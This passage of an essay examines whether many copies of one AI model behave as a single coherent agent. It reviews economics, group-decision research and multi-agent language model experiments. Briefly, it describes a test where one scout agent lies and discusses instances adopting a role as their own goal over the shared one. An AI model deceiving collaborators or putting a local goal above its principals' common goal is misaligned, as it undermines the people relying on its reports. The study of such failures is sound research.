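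A developer who trains one policy for all copies therefore can't improve it by retraining a single copy. At least two copies have to change. In the taxi game, small changes are enough. If one taxi goes home 60% of the time, the other should always go to work, which raises the average to 1.6, and the first should then always go home. Emmons and colleagues call the coin-tossing solution unstable for this reason. They found that the best shared strategy was unstable in 36% to 60% of randomly generated games with two to five players, depending on the size of the game. They found no such instability in games that reward everyone for choosing the same action.

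Identical agents sometimes do best when they don't try to divide the work. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Any other combination earns nothing. If each robot chose *b* one time in ten and *c* otherwise, they would get the right split only 39% of the time, so they should all choose *a*. The robots have no reliable way to get the larger reward, but an observer might conclude that they don't care about it.

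Talking doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Aspnes's *Leader election* recounts Dana Angluin's 1980 result that processors in a ring cannot elect a leader if they start out identical and run the same deterministic program. They all send and receive the same messages and end each round in the same state, so if one declares itself leader, they all do.

Language model instances can usually avoid this because their outputs are partly random. Four instances could each announce a number between one and a million, then take tasks in order of their numbers. If the numbers are truly random, the chance of a tie is about six in a million. But copies of one model may well tend to produce the same numbers, so it is safer for the owner to supply them from an ordinary random-number generator.

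### Do roles bring back local goals?

It's even simpler to put a label in each context, such as "you are instance 3 of 4". If all the instances follow the same rule, "do the task with your number", every task gets done. Emmons and colleagues stress that agents with a shared strategy can behave differently, because what an agent does can depend on its situation. With labels, the taxis can earn 2 every time with identical weights.

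However, labels tend to turn into roles. "You are instance 3" is a fact that an instance can combine with the common goal. "You are responsible for safety in department A" might be a fact about the division of work or a new goal, depending on how the instance interprets it. The interpretation matters when the role and the common goal conflict. Suppose A's instance has $5 million, which would avert one accident in A or five in department B. It should give the money to B as soon as it learns this if it treats its role as only a fact, but it will keep the money if the role has become its goal.

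There are degrees between these. Let λ be the value that A's instance puts on averting an accident in B, relative to 1 for an accident in A. Handing over the money is worth 5λ to the instance and keeping the money is worth 1, so it hands the money over whenever λ is above 1/5. More generally, a fully informed instance will tolerate a price gap of up to 1/λ between its own department and another. At a λ of 0.5, it would correct the five-to-one gap but leave any gap smaller than two to one. Roles can therefore partly restore the incoherence. Experiments with conflicting instructions can indicate how large λ is in practice.

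An owner may even want λ below 1 in some roles. A reviewer keen to finish the project on time will probably let errors through, and a group whose members readily conform to the majority gains little from extra members. Firms separate auditors from sales staff for similar reasons.

Even if λ were exactly 1, an instance that sees only department A's files would keep the money, because it wouldn't know about department B's cheaper projects.

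## Studies of human organizations that separate the three causes

A human manager who holds on to a safety budget may not know of a better use for it, may not have worked one out, or may want to keep the money. All three causes are present in most firms, but one or two are largely absent in a few field studies, and experimenters can remove them in the laboratory.

### An airline whose departments want the same thing

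*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to isolating decomposition in a real firm. A large US airline gave the researchers its bookings, fares, demand forecasts and pricing code. A January 2023 draft describes data on about 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years.

One department of the airline decides where to fly and how many seats to provide. The pricing department draws up a list of permitted fares for each route, and the revenue management department forecasts demand. A program then combines these inputs and sets the number of seats to sell at each fare on each flight. Hortaçsu and colleagues found no sign of conflicting incentives in the airline's performance measures, so they assume that all the departments try to maximize the firm's profit.

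The departments contradict each other anyway. The forecasters' own demand models imply that, in 98% of the sample, a fare higher than the lowest on the menu would bring in more money from fewer passengers. This matters because the program defaults to the lowest fare when a flight has plenty of empty seats. In an earlier draft, Hortaçsu and colleagues also reported a glitch that allocated seats to nonexistent fares in 11% of the sample.

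The forecasters know the fares are too low but have no authority over the fare menu, so they exaggerate demand. Their forecasts averaged 15% above actual sales, and the gap was largest in the early weeks of booking, at nearly 25%. The program then holds back seats for passengers who won't come and charges more for the rest. Even with this workaround, 38% of flights had fares that were too low. No single belief about demand could explain both the fare menus and the forecasts.

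In a simulation, the pricing department removed every fare that the demand models showed to be too low, and revenue fell by 5%. The models and the program both assume that passengers have no other flight to choose from, so the new fare menus were based on an error. If the forecasters had exaggerated their forecasts less, the airline would have lost money, and if they had exaggerated over 50% more, it would have gained less than 1%. Each department was doing about as well as it could, given what the other one did. But a single decision-maker with unbiased forecasts, pricing all of a route's flights together, would have earned an estimated 14% more on the routes where the researchers could compute the answer.

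Arrow's managers can get stuck in the same way, when each keeps selling parts separately because the others do. Decomposition doesn't account for the whole 14%, though, because the single decision-maker in the simulation also has a better program. The airline's real program lumps all future demand into one period and doesn't account for setting prices again the next day, and its code has hardly changed in 25 years. Those flaws reflect limits of computation, which are also the reason for the division of labour. Even for the smallest flights, choosing fares and seat allocations jointly would mean searching more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. More computing power would probably recover some of the loss, but even the researchers could solve the full problem only for routes with up to two flights a day.

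An owner who replaced these departments with AI copies that all pursued profit would gain nothing from the common goal, because the staff apparently had one already. A small exception is that the airline also scores forecasters on accuracy, which may be why they don't exaggerate even more. Sharing information would not have been enough either. If the pricing department had adopted the forecasters' models without other changes, the airline would have lost 5% of its revenue, because someone also had to redesign how the parts fitted together.

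### Conglomerates whose divisions compete for money

A conglomerate's head office collects the cash that its divisions earn and decides which of them may invest it, an arrangement economists call an internal capital market. An owner who wanted only profit would send each dollar wherever it earned most. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) shows how self-interest can lead the head office to send money elsewhere, even if the chief executive knows exactly how productive every division is.

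In their model, a division manager divides his time between running the division and polishing his résumé. A better résumé gets him better outside offers, so the chief executive has to give him more to keep him. Managers of weak divisions spend more time on their résumés because they give up less by neglecting their work. A manager also enjoys running a bigger operation, so the chief executive can satisfy him with either cash or a larger investment budget.

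Suppose she gets 5 cents' worth of private benefit from every dollar the firm produces, and he gets 10 cents' worth from every dollar his division produces. She moves investment from a strong division to his. The strong division's output falls by $300,000 and his rises by $200,000, so the firm loses $100,000. Her share of that loss is $5,000. He gains $20,000, so she can pay him $20,000 less in cash, which she would rather keep under her control. She comes out $15,000 ahead. The firm is paying more for a dollar of output in one division than in another, although nobody has made a mistake.

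This requires conflicts of interest at two levels, the manager's and the chief executive's. A chief executive who shared the shareholders' interests would pay the ambitious manager in cash and leave the allocation of investment unchanged.

The model has no data of its own, but other economists have looked for the pattern. *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) uses a similar model of internal power struggles to predict that money will flow towards inefficient divisions when divisions differ greatly in resources and opportunities. According to *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), NBER's summary of an early version, the data were 108,050 yearly records of business segments from 1979 to 1993. Diversified firms were worth on average 9.6% less than the values of single-business firms would suggest. Rajan and colleagues found that firms misallocated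 more investment, and sold at a larger discount, when their divisions' opportunities differed more.

Ignorance could produce much the same result, since a head office that owns a shoe factory and a chemical plant probably understands each of them less well than one that owns two shoe factories. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) provides better evidence for divergent interests. Scharfstein examined 165 conglomerates as they were in 1979 and measured an industry's opportunities by its Q, the ratio of firms' market value to the replacement cost of their assets. Divisions in high-Q manufacturing industries tended to invest less than independent firms in the same industry, and divisions in low-Q industries tended to invest more. The distortion was larger in conglomerates whose top managers owned little of the stock.

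The number of shares managers own affects their motive to please shareholders, but would not obviously affect how much information head office has. This is still only a correlation, and managers with a lot of their own money in the firm may also take more trouble to learn about its divisions.

Scharfstein and Stein report an objection by Judith Chevalier, who argued in 1999 that conglomerate divisions may differ from independent firms in ways the data don't show. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein answered it the same year by following divisions that conglomerates spun off as separate companies. A division's investment responded much less to its opportunities before the spin-off than after. This comparison deals with Chevalier's objection, but a spin-off changes two causes at once, because it ends the competition for head office's money and also hands the investment decision to people who know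 the business.

If AI copies really share a goal, they have no reason to advance their own careers, and this kind of waste should disappear. It is hard to say how much of firms' incoherence would disappear with it. The 9.6% discount is a difference in market value that may have several causes, and some economists dispute that diversification caused it at all, so comparing it with the airline's 14% doesn't show that decomposition does more harm than politics.

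### Underwriters who read the same file

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test of individual judgment at an insurance company. Executives wrote realistic descriptions of invented customers, and underwriters, working independently, each set premiums for some of them. For pairs of underwriters who had judged the same customer, Kahneman and colleagues divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. For example, premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, which gives 55%.

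That was also the median result, whereas the company's executives had expected about 10%. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter happened to handle the file.

Local information can't explain the difference in premiums, because both underwriters had the same description. Divergent interests are also unlikely to explain it, since nobody stood to gain from an invented customer. That leaves individual judgment, including whatever each underwriter had learned from earlier cases. The price gaps are substantial, but the premiums in the example differ by a factor of only about 1.8, much less than the five-to-one gap between departments A and B.

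Shared weights should help more with this cause than with any other. Two instances that read the same file differ only by chance, and their owner can switch the randomness off or average the answers of several instances. Averaging four independent judgments halves the typical random error. The insurance company could also have averaged judgments, but it would have had to pay four underwriters for every customer.

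But the audit only measured disagreement, so copies that all made the same mistake would do very well in it.

### Groups with a common interest in the laboratory

Experimenters can give everyone the same best outcome and see whether the group reaches it. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) did so in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds of a game in which each student privately chose an effort from 1 to 7 and then earned, in dollars,

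0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earns $1.30, the highest amount possible, if everyone chooses 7, and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. A student who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10 cents. The students knew these payoffs but could not talk to each other.

Within a few rounds, the lowest effort in all seven groups was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing it. Pairs who played together repeatedly nearly always reached 7. The large groups could fail without any student being selfish or confused, because choosing 7 over 6 pays only if the chance that everybody else will choose 7 is better than even. In a group of 15, a student would have to be about 95% sure that each of the other 14 will choose 7.

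AI copies might do better if their goals are about the world rather than about themselves, though the experiment doesn't test this. The students all preferred the same outcome, but each paid for their own wasted effort. If they had cared only about the group's total earnings, one student's move from 6 to 7 would have gained the group $2.90 when everyone else chose 7 and lost it 10 cents otherwise. The move would then have been worth making with a 3.3% chance that everyone else chose 7, or about 78% confidence in each of them. A goal about the world therefore makes the problem much easier, but a member who feels sure that somebody will choose 1 should still choose 1.

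Roberto Weber found a way for people to avoid the trap in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006). He started with pairs, who coordinate easily, and slowly added members until each group had twelve. Some of these groups kept their effort high, unlike groups that began at full size. Knowing the group's history mattered because it let newcomers expect high effort from the others. An owner of AI instances can put that history into every new context, or write "everyone chooses 7". This may be about the easiest kind of incoherence for an AI collective to fix, because it takes one short message that every member believes.

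Divided facts are harder to deal with. In a hidden profile, each member of a group knows only some of the facts, and the best option looks worse than another until the members pool what they know. Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. Ann has eight strengths and four weaknesses, and Bob has four of each. Everyone knows all of Ann's weaknesses and all of Bob's strengths. The experimenter divides the other facts among the four, so that each person also knows two of Ann's strengths and one of Bob's weaknesses. Each person therefore sees two strengths and four weaknesses in Ann, but four strengths and one weakness in Bob. All four prefer Bob, although together they know enough to see that Ann is better.

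Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), with groups of four students choosing a student body president. The best candidate was chosen by 83% of the groups when every member had all the facts, but by fewer than a quarter when the facts were divided among members, even though they could talk just as freely. The members had no stake in any candidate, and there were few enough facts for one person to handle. The worse choices therefore came from the division of information and the way people discuss what they know.

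Part of the explanation is probability. If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30%. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of how groups decide when facts are divided among their members, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact. Groups decided better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. Communicating through computers instead of in person made no difference to their decisions.

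The hidden-profile result is the human finding that most resembles the critical experiment for AI collectives, because the members' interests are aligned and only their information differs. A fact that only one member holds is less likely to come up in discussion, since nobody else can mention it. Copies of an AI could remove that disadvantage, because an instance can list every fact in its context in seconds, but only if each instance does so and the others give those facts proper weight. So far, groups of language models have shown a similar weakness to human groups in hidden-profile tasks.

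### What cheaper communication did to firms

Computers have already made it much easier to send and process information within firms. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen separated the effects of technologies that help people find information from the effects of technologies that help them talk to each other. They studied American and European manufacturing firms.

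Better access to information and easier communication had opposite effects on who makes decisions. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with software that gave them data about the whole business, and production workers had more in firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both had less autonomy in firms with internal networks that made communication easier. To explain this, Bloom and colleagues assume that people pass difficult problems up to their superiors. Someone with better information can solve more problems without help, while internal networks make it easier to ask for help.

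To check that the technology caused the difference, they used circumstances that affected its price or spread but presumably had no direct effect on how firms organize themselves. For example, telecommunications regulation made data networks more expensive in some countries than in others. The results supported their explanation.

Patel's picture of a central AI that makes every important decision relies on easier communication, which centralizes decisions. Easier access to information has the opposite effect, and AI makes both easier. A capable instance running department B can solve most of B's problems itself, so it may have less reason to consult headquarters, even if headquarters would reply quickly. Bloom and colleagues measured who decides, not whether the decisions fit together, so their study can't show whether either technology made firms more coherent.

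### A survey of intelligence and coherence

These studies examine particular ways organizations fail. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, asked more broadly in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) whether more intelligent things behave more coherently. He recruited 14 people with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing one fixed utility function. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

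He averaged the rankings and found that entities rated more intelligent were rated less coherent among living creatures, among models and among organizations. He argued that if systems become less coherent as they become more capable, a superintelligent AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal relentlessly.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment, and its main weakness is that it measured opinions. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed strongly about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Critics suspect that many raters were judging simplicity instead. A thermostat's behaviour is easier to describe than a government's, but that doesn't make the thermostat better at pursuing goals. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the possibility that people see incoherence wherever they don't understand a plan. In 2026, researchers followed up by measuring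 the behaviour of AI models directly.

The result for organizations has another problem, because the list includes only organizations that somebody thought of. Suppose half of all organizations are intelligent, half are coherent, and the two traits are unrelated. If people remember only organizations with at least one of the traits, every unintelligent organization on the list will be coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones will be. The list would then show a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence, even though the two are unrelated among organizations as a whole.

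Many critics thought the ranking mattered little even if it was right, because an incoherent agent can still be powerful. The raters placed the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet its laws bind everyone in the country. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this by suggesting that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An organization that coherently applies 90% of 100 units of capability has 90 units to put toward its goal, while one that applies only 30% of 1,000 units has 300. Developers and customers presumably select AI systems for effectiveness, so they could end up with systems that are less coherent than today's but more effective at pursuing a bad goal.

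The survey also does not show why the organizations scored as they did. The more capable ones are probably larger, so they have more people who can disagree, more messages to send and more ways to divide a problem. Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing the ratings with the share of an organization's money, staff or time that goes to activities with no direct link to its mission. This measure would detect the managers who polish their résumés but would mostly miss the problem at the airline. Everyone there was working on the firm's revenue, and the firm still earned less than a single decision-maker could have.

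## Experiments on AI groups given one shared task

Researchers can give every member of an AI group the same weights and the same task and divide only the facts among them, which nobody can do with people. Anthropic did this in 2026 with a hidden-profile test much like the choice between Ann and Bob. Four instances of one Claude model discussed a decision with two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted.

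Anthropic ran 400 trials per model. The better option won a majority in only 17–36% of trials for most models, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5, the most capable model tested. A single instance that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

If a majority of four means at least three votes, four members voting by coin toss would have reached a majority for the better option 31% of the time. So most of these groups did about as well as chance, or worse, on a question that any one member could have answered if given the whole file.

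### Why the groups chose badly

This study comes close to the critical experiment for AI collectives. The single instance and the groups used the same model and the same facts, so poor judgment of candidates by the model doesn't explain why the groups failed. No member had anything to gain from the worse option, and the whole file fitted easily into one context.

The single instance in Anthropic's test also didn't have to discuss anything or vote, so some of the groups' shortfall could come from discussion itself, or from votes that ended two against two, rather than from dividing the facts. Stasser and Titus measured the effect of dividing the facts more cleanly, by comparing their student groups with other groups in which everyone had every fact.

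If each instance had begun by posting all its facts, all four would have known what the single instance knew, and the group should have scored close to 100%. Because the instances could talk, nearly all of their loss came from a poor rule for what to say and what to believe, whereas the two shop managers, who couldn't talk, lost something even under their best rule.

Mythos 5 closed about three quarters of the gap between 36% and 100%. With 400 trials, chance could shift the result by only a few points either way, so it doesn't explain the jump. I read the jump as evidence that models can acquire the skill of pooling facts. But we can't tell from one model what produced it, because Mythos 5 differs from the others in general ability and presumably in much of its training.

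Mythos 5 might just trust its colleagues more, which would help in a hidden profile but would also make it easy to deceive. Another of Anthropic's tests counts against this explanation. An instance had to make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped, so a careful listener could notice contradictions. As that rate rose, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 was apparently better both at accepting a true report that only one source could give and at discounting a false one.

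Picking the worse candidate lowers a group's output, but the group's goals may still be consistent. A firm would be inconsistent if it used both arrangements. Suppose one office gives the complete file to a single instance and another divides the same file among four. The first office hires Ann and the second hires Bob. No single set of beliefs about the candidates explains both choices, even though every instance had the goal of choosing the best candidate.

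### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

In a hidden profile, the experimenter divides the information on purpose. Usually an owner divides a task in the hope of doing it better, and whether that works depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
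- In a centralized group, one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized group, all the agents talk to each other.
- A hybrid group has a central agent but also lets the others talk.

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarized a first version of the study, which covered 180 combinations of model, task and group. The current version covers 260, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Each group had the same total budget of steps as the single agent it was compared with. The table shows how much better or worse the groups did, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

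| Task | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| System administration and similar | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | −39% | −70% |

Unlike the planning game, financial analysis divides naturally among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another follows news about mergers. In the game, a single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. In a centralized group, only the agent that crafted the wall did anything necessary. The group assigned another agent to research the recipe, although looking it up was instant, and a third to check the inventory, although everybody could already see it.

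Every member could see the state of the game, so local information can't explain much of this loss. The groups divided a problem that didn't need dividing, and the division used up part of a fixed budget. By Kim and colleagues' measure of overhead, centralized groups used almost four times as much computation as a single agent, and hybrid groups about six times as much. The losses might be smaller if each member had a full budget of its own.

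This study is most often cited for reporting that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized groups only 4.4 times. Kim and Liu explained error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The current version of the paper defines these figures more narrowly, as an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records. It also compares the groups' failure rate with a single agent's, and that ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails at half its tasks, a ratio of 1.2 means that the group fails at 60%. This effect is much smaller than "17 times" suggests, though having somebody check the work does seem to help.

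A group of agents working independently can contradict itself. If one agent concludes that a company's costs are rising and another that they are falling, the program that joins their outputs will put both conclusions in the report. Readers would see an organization with inconsistent beliefs, but the contradiction is there only because nobody compared the two paragraphs.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this threshold predicted whether a group would help or hurt in 94% of cases on the software and system administration tasks. They call it a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. That seems right, because a single agent that already scores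 90% leaves a group almost no room to improve, and in the four original sets of tasks, the two with the lowest single-agent scores were also the easiest to research in parallel.

The rule implies that as models improve, single agents will score above 45% on more of today's tasks, so owners will have less reason to use groups for them. Owners would then use groups mainly for work that is still too hard or too large for one instance.

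### What each extra agent adds

Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Ord (2026) in which a group's output grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At those powers, sixteen agents produce between 3.8 and 6.6 times as much as one agent, whereas a power of 1 would give sixteen times as much.

In Imas and colleagues' model of firm size, this power plays the same role as *y*, the ability to coordinate, when firms are large. With Ord's values, their formula gives a best size of about two to four or five agents, compared with six for their human specialists. They warn that the powers probably understate what groups are worth, because the powers don't measure speed. Sixteen agents that do five agents' work in an hour may be more valuable than one agent that needs five hours.

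Sixteen agents also may not do sixteen times as much work as one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits curves to results for one, four and sixteen agents on a computer security benchmark and a web research benchmark. By its fits, sixteen agents wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens as one on the security tasks and 7.4 times as many on the research tasks. Output per agent can therefore fall partly because each agent stops sooner. The paper says that such limited data do not establish a scaling law.

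When agents answer the same question, much of the waste is repetition. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, borrowed a formula that statisticians use for surveys whose respondents resemble each other. It converts *N* agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Here ρ measures how closely the agents' answers agree, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. Even a moderate ρ removes most of the benefit of a large group. With a ρ of 0.5, thirty agents count as only 1.9 independent agents, and adding more can never raise that above 2.

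Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to thirty copies of small open models answer questions separately, then revise their answers twice after reading each other's. On hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.97 before the agents read each other's answers, and thirty agents gave no more variety of answers than one. On arithmetic word problems, where the agents could write any number, they started with much more variety, but debate removed most of it, raising ρ from 0.51 to 0.78. By a measure based on the variety of answers, thirty debating agents counted as about 1.8 agents, while thirty that only reread their own answers counted as about six.

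The debaters often corrected their mistakes, but apparently because they were asked to think again, not because of what the others said. In a control condition, agents that read answers to unrelated questions improved on the word problems about as much as agents that reread their own work. Only groups that mixed different models exceeded the ceiling on variety. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Much larger models may behave differently, although results from one of Google's smaller commercial models fitted the same formula.

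Waste from duplicate answers is almost the opposite of organizational incoherence. When thirty copies of an AI all give the same answer, they are consistent with each other, but twenty-nine of them add very little.

Larger groups can do worse than smaller ones. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debating groups became more accurate up to four agents and then less accurate. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in groups that run on one model, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents. On logic and abstract algebra, groups of eight built on Llama-3.1-70B were over 27% less accurate than a single agent. The paper attributes the decline to repeated information and conflicting lines of argument. The agents produced both themselves, since they had all received the same question.

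### Two agents, one program

Software is a harder test because the parts of a program depend on each other in detail. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each add a feature to the same program. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time, but each sees only the description of its own feature. Afterwards, a tool merges their changes and tests both features. The researchers wrote a version that contains all the features, so they are known to be compatible, but most pairs require changes to overlapping code.

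Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of 652 tasks, each of which required adding two features. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought another feature that had to work, success would have fallen somewhat even without any trouble between the agents. If each agent succeeded independently of the others, a success rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The real groups did clearly worse, so the agents seem to have interfered with each other more as the groups grew.

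The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced the number of conflicting edits. When an agent described its plan in its first message, conflicts occurred in 29% of cases instead of 52%. But pairs that could send messages didn't succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. In one case, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit, so their changes merged without a conflict, but the program failed because they had never discussed the values their code would use.

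Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. Poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered, caused 26%. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the largest group, 42%, one agent had explained clearly what it was doing, but the other carried on as if the first weren't doing it. For instance, one agent said where it would insert a list of settings that the other's code needed, but the other wrote its code as though the list would never exist.

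Sending more information would not have prevented that failure, since the information had arrived. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be lying, but an agent working on a separate copy of the program has to rely on what its partner tells it.

These pairs do not perfectly fit the economic definition of a team, because each agent was told to get its own feature into the merged program. An agent could take that as a reason to protect its feature at the other agent's expense. But the causes Khatua and colleagues describe look more like inattention than rivalry. Agents behave much worse in experiments that give them openly conflicting instructions.

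### Eighty agents building a game

Anthropic gave its largest groups, swarms of 10 to 80 agents, a common product from the start. Each swarm had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted proposed changes to the game, which the group could merge into the main version.

Anthropic measured the share of proposals that the swarm merged and the degree to which agents worked on files that others had also written. The five models it tested behaved in strikingly different ways:

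- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their proposals, and merged a smaller share as the swarm grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively and left most of them unmerged. Proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but each agent kept almost entirely to its own files.
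- Sonnet 5 merged most of its proposals while its agents also shared files to a fairly high degree.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had in effect made the project nearly decomposable, like the watches in Simon's parable that are built from separate subassemblies. This is a reasonable way to avoid collisions, but it works less well if the game's combat system and economy have to fit together, because an agent then has to change both.

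Anthropic also varied the instructions, giving some swarms a list of team roles and making one agent chief executive in others. Neither change made much difference. Assigning roles in the prompt apparently isn't enough to fix poor coordination.

All the games were bad. They ran too fast for a human player, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. A high merge rate therefore shows that the agents' changes were technically compatible, but is little evidence that they added up to a game anybody would want to play. A low merge rate does not show that the agents wanted different games, either. Hundreds of abandoned proposals amount to a lot of wasted work, but every agent had the same instruction and could have been following it sincerely.

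Swarms do much better when the parts of a job hardly affect each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task in which one agent's miss didn't harm the others' work. The agents ran on Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the swarm found were in places where the separate agents weren't told to look, and within the core code the two methods found about as many flaws per token. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw.

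### A lasting limit or a missing skill

One explanation for these losses is that developers have trained models to work alone. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this will change. In 2025, people coordinated agents mostly through elaborate prompts that fixed each agent's role and the number of agents to start. Users once had to tell models to think step by step, until developers trained them to do it unprompted. Epoch AI expects developers to train models to coordinate too, using large amounts of computing power to let instances practise together. Trained agents could then decide how to divide a task and what to do when their work conflicts.

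*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this argument so far. It describes a model trained to work as an organization, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists who communicate through a message board. All of them run on the same weights and differ only in context. After each task, training rewards every agent for the whole organization's result, without estimating who contributed what. A time limit makes parallel work worthwhile. This kind of training could separate the goal "the user gets help" from "I help the user".

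The trained model scored higher as an organization of eight specialists than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, its score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Two models without this training, one of which started from the same base model, each scored lower as an organization than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. This is strong evidence that coordination is at least partly a skill that models can learn through training.

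During training, the organizations also came to look more like firms, though nobody had told them to add managers. The share of specialists hired to lead others rose from about 1% to 11% on software projects, and the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Radner's processors also needed layers to combine many reports quickly, so some hierarchy may simply be an efficient way to handle the work of reading.

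But the gains were modest. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as the whole organization, it achieved about four fifths of the improvement. So most of the benefit came from doing more work, and the organization's main advantage was finishing about three times faster. On the coding benchmarks, using an organization didn't help at all. That fits team theory, since the parts of a program are closely linked, although better training might change the result.

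Training can also teach agents to avoid each other. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researchers say that groups trained together easily settle into working independently. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did something similar with their files. An agent in such a group may gain nothing if it alone changes its behavior, like one of Arrow's managers when none sends parts to assembly. A method that rewards small improvements may therefore never find the better arrangement. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and most of the rest to single agents that can work for longer.

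Anthropic is less confident than Epoch AI that the problem will go away by itself. It writes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from more intelligent or better-aligned individuals. Its own results are mixed. Hidden-profile scores rose with general ability, but Sonnet 5 shared files better than the more capable Mythos Preview. Both results are compatible with Epoch AI's argument, which depends on deliberate training rather than ability alone.

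Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is less optimistic. It suggests that research progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to divide, coordinate and combine their work. Historically, those means have improved fast enough to keep up with the number of researchers, but they might not if AI suddenly made researchers abundant.

I think most of the losses in these experiments come from missing skill. In the hidden-profile test and in CooperBench, a single instance could do the whole job, so a group could in principle have matched it by sharing everything. Even if models scored 100% on hidden profiles, we still wouldn't know whether a lasting limit appears when no member can read all the relevant material, as in a large firm. To find such a limit, researchers would have to give a well-trained group more relevant material than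 any one context can hold, with many connections between the parts, and let it make several decisions that ought to agree. They could then compare how much different members give up to get the same result. None of these experiments made that comparison, and counting failed tasks can't replace it.

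## Experiments on whether instances of one model act as one agent

The agents in those experiments shared a task. In the same August 2026 paper, Anthropic also described what copies of one model do when their tasks can't all succeed.

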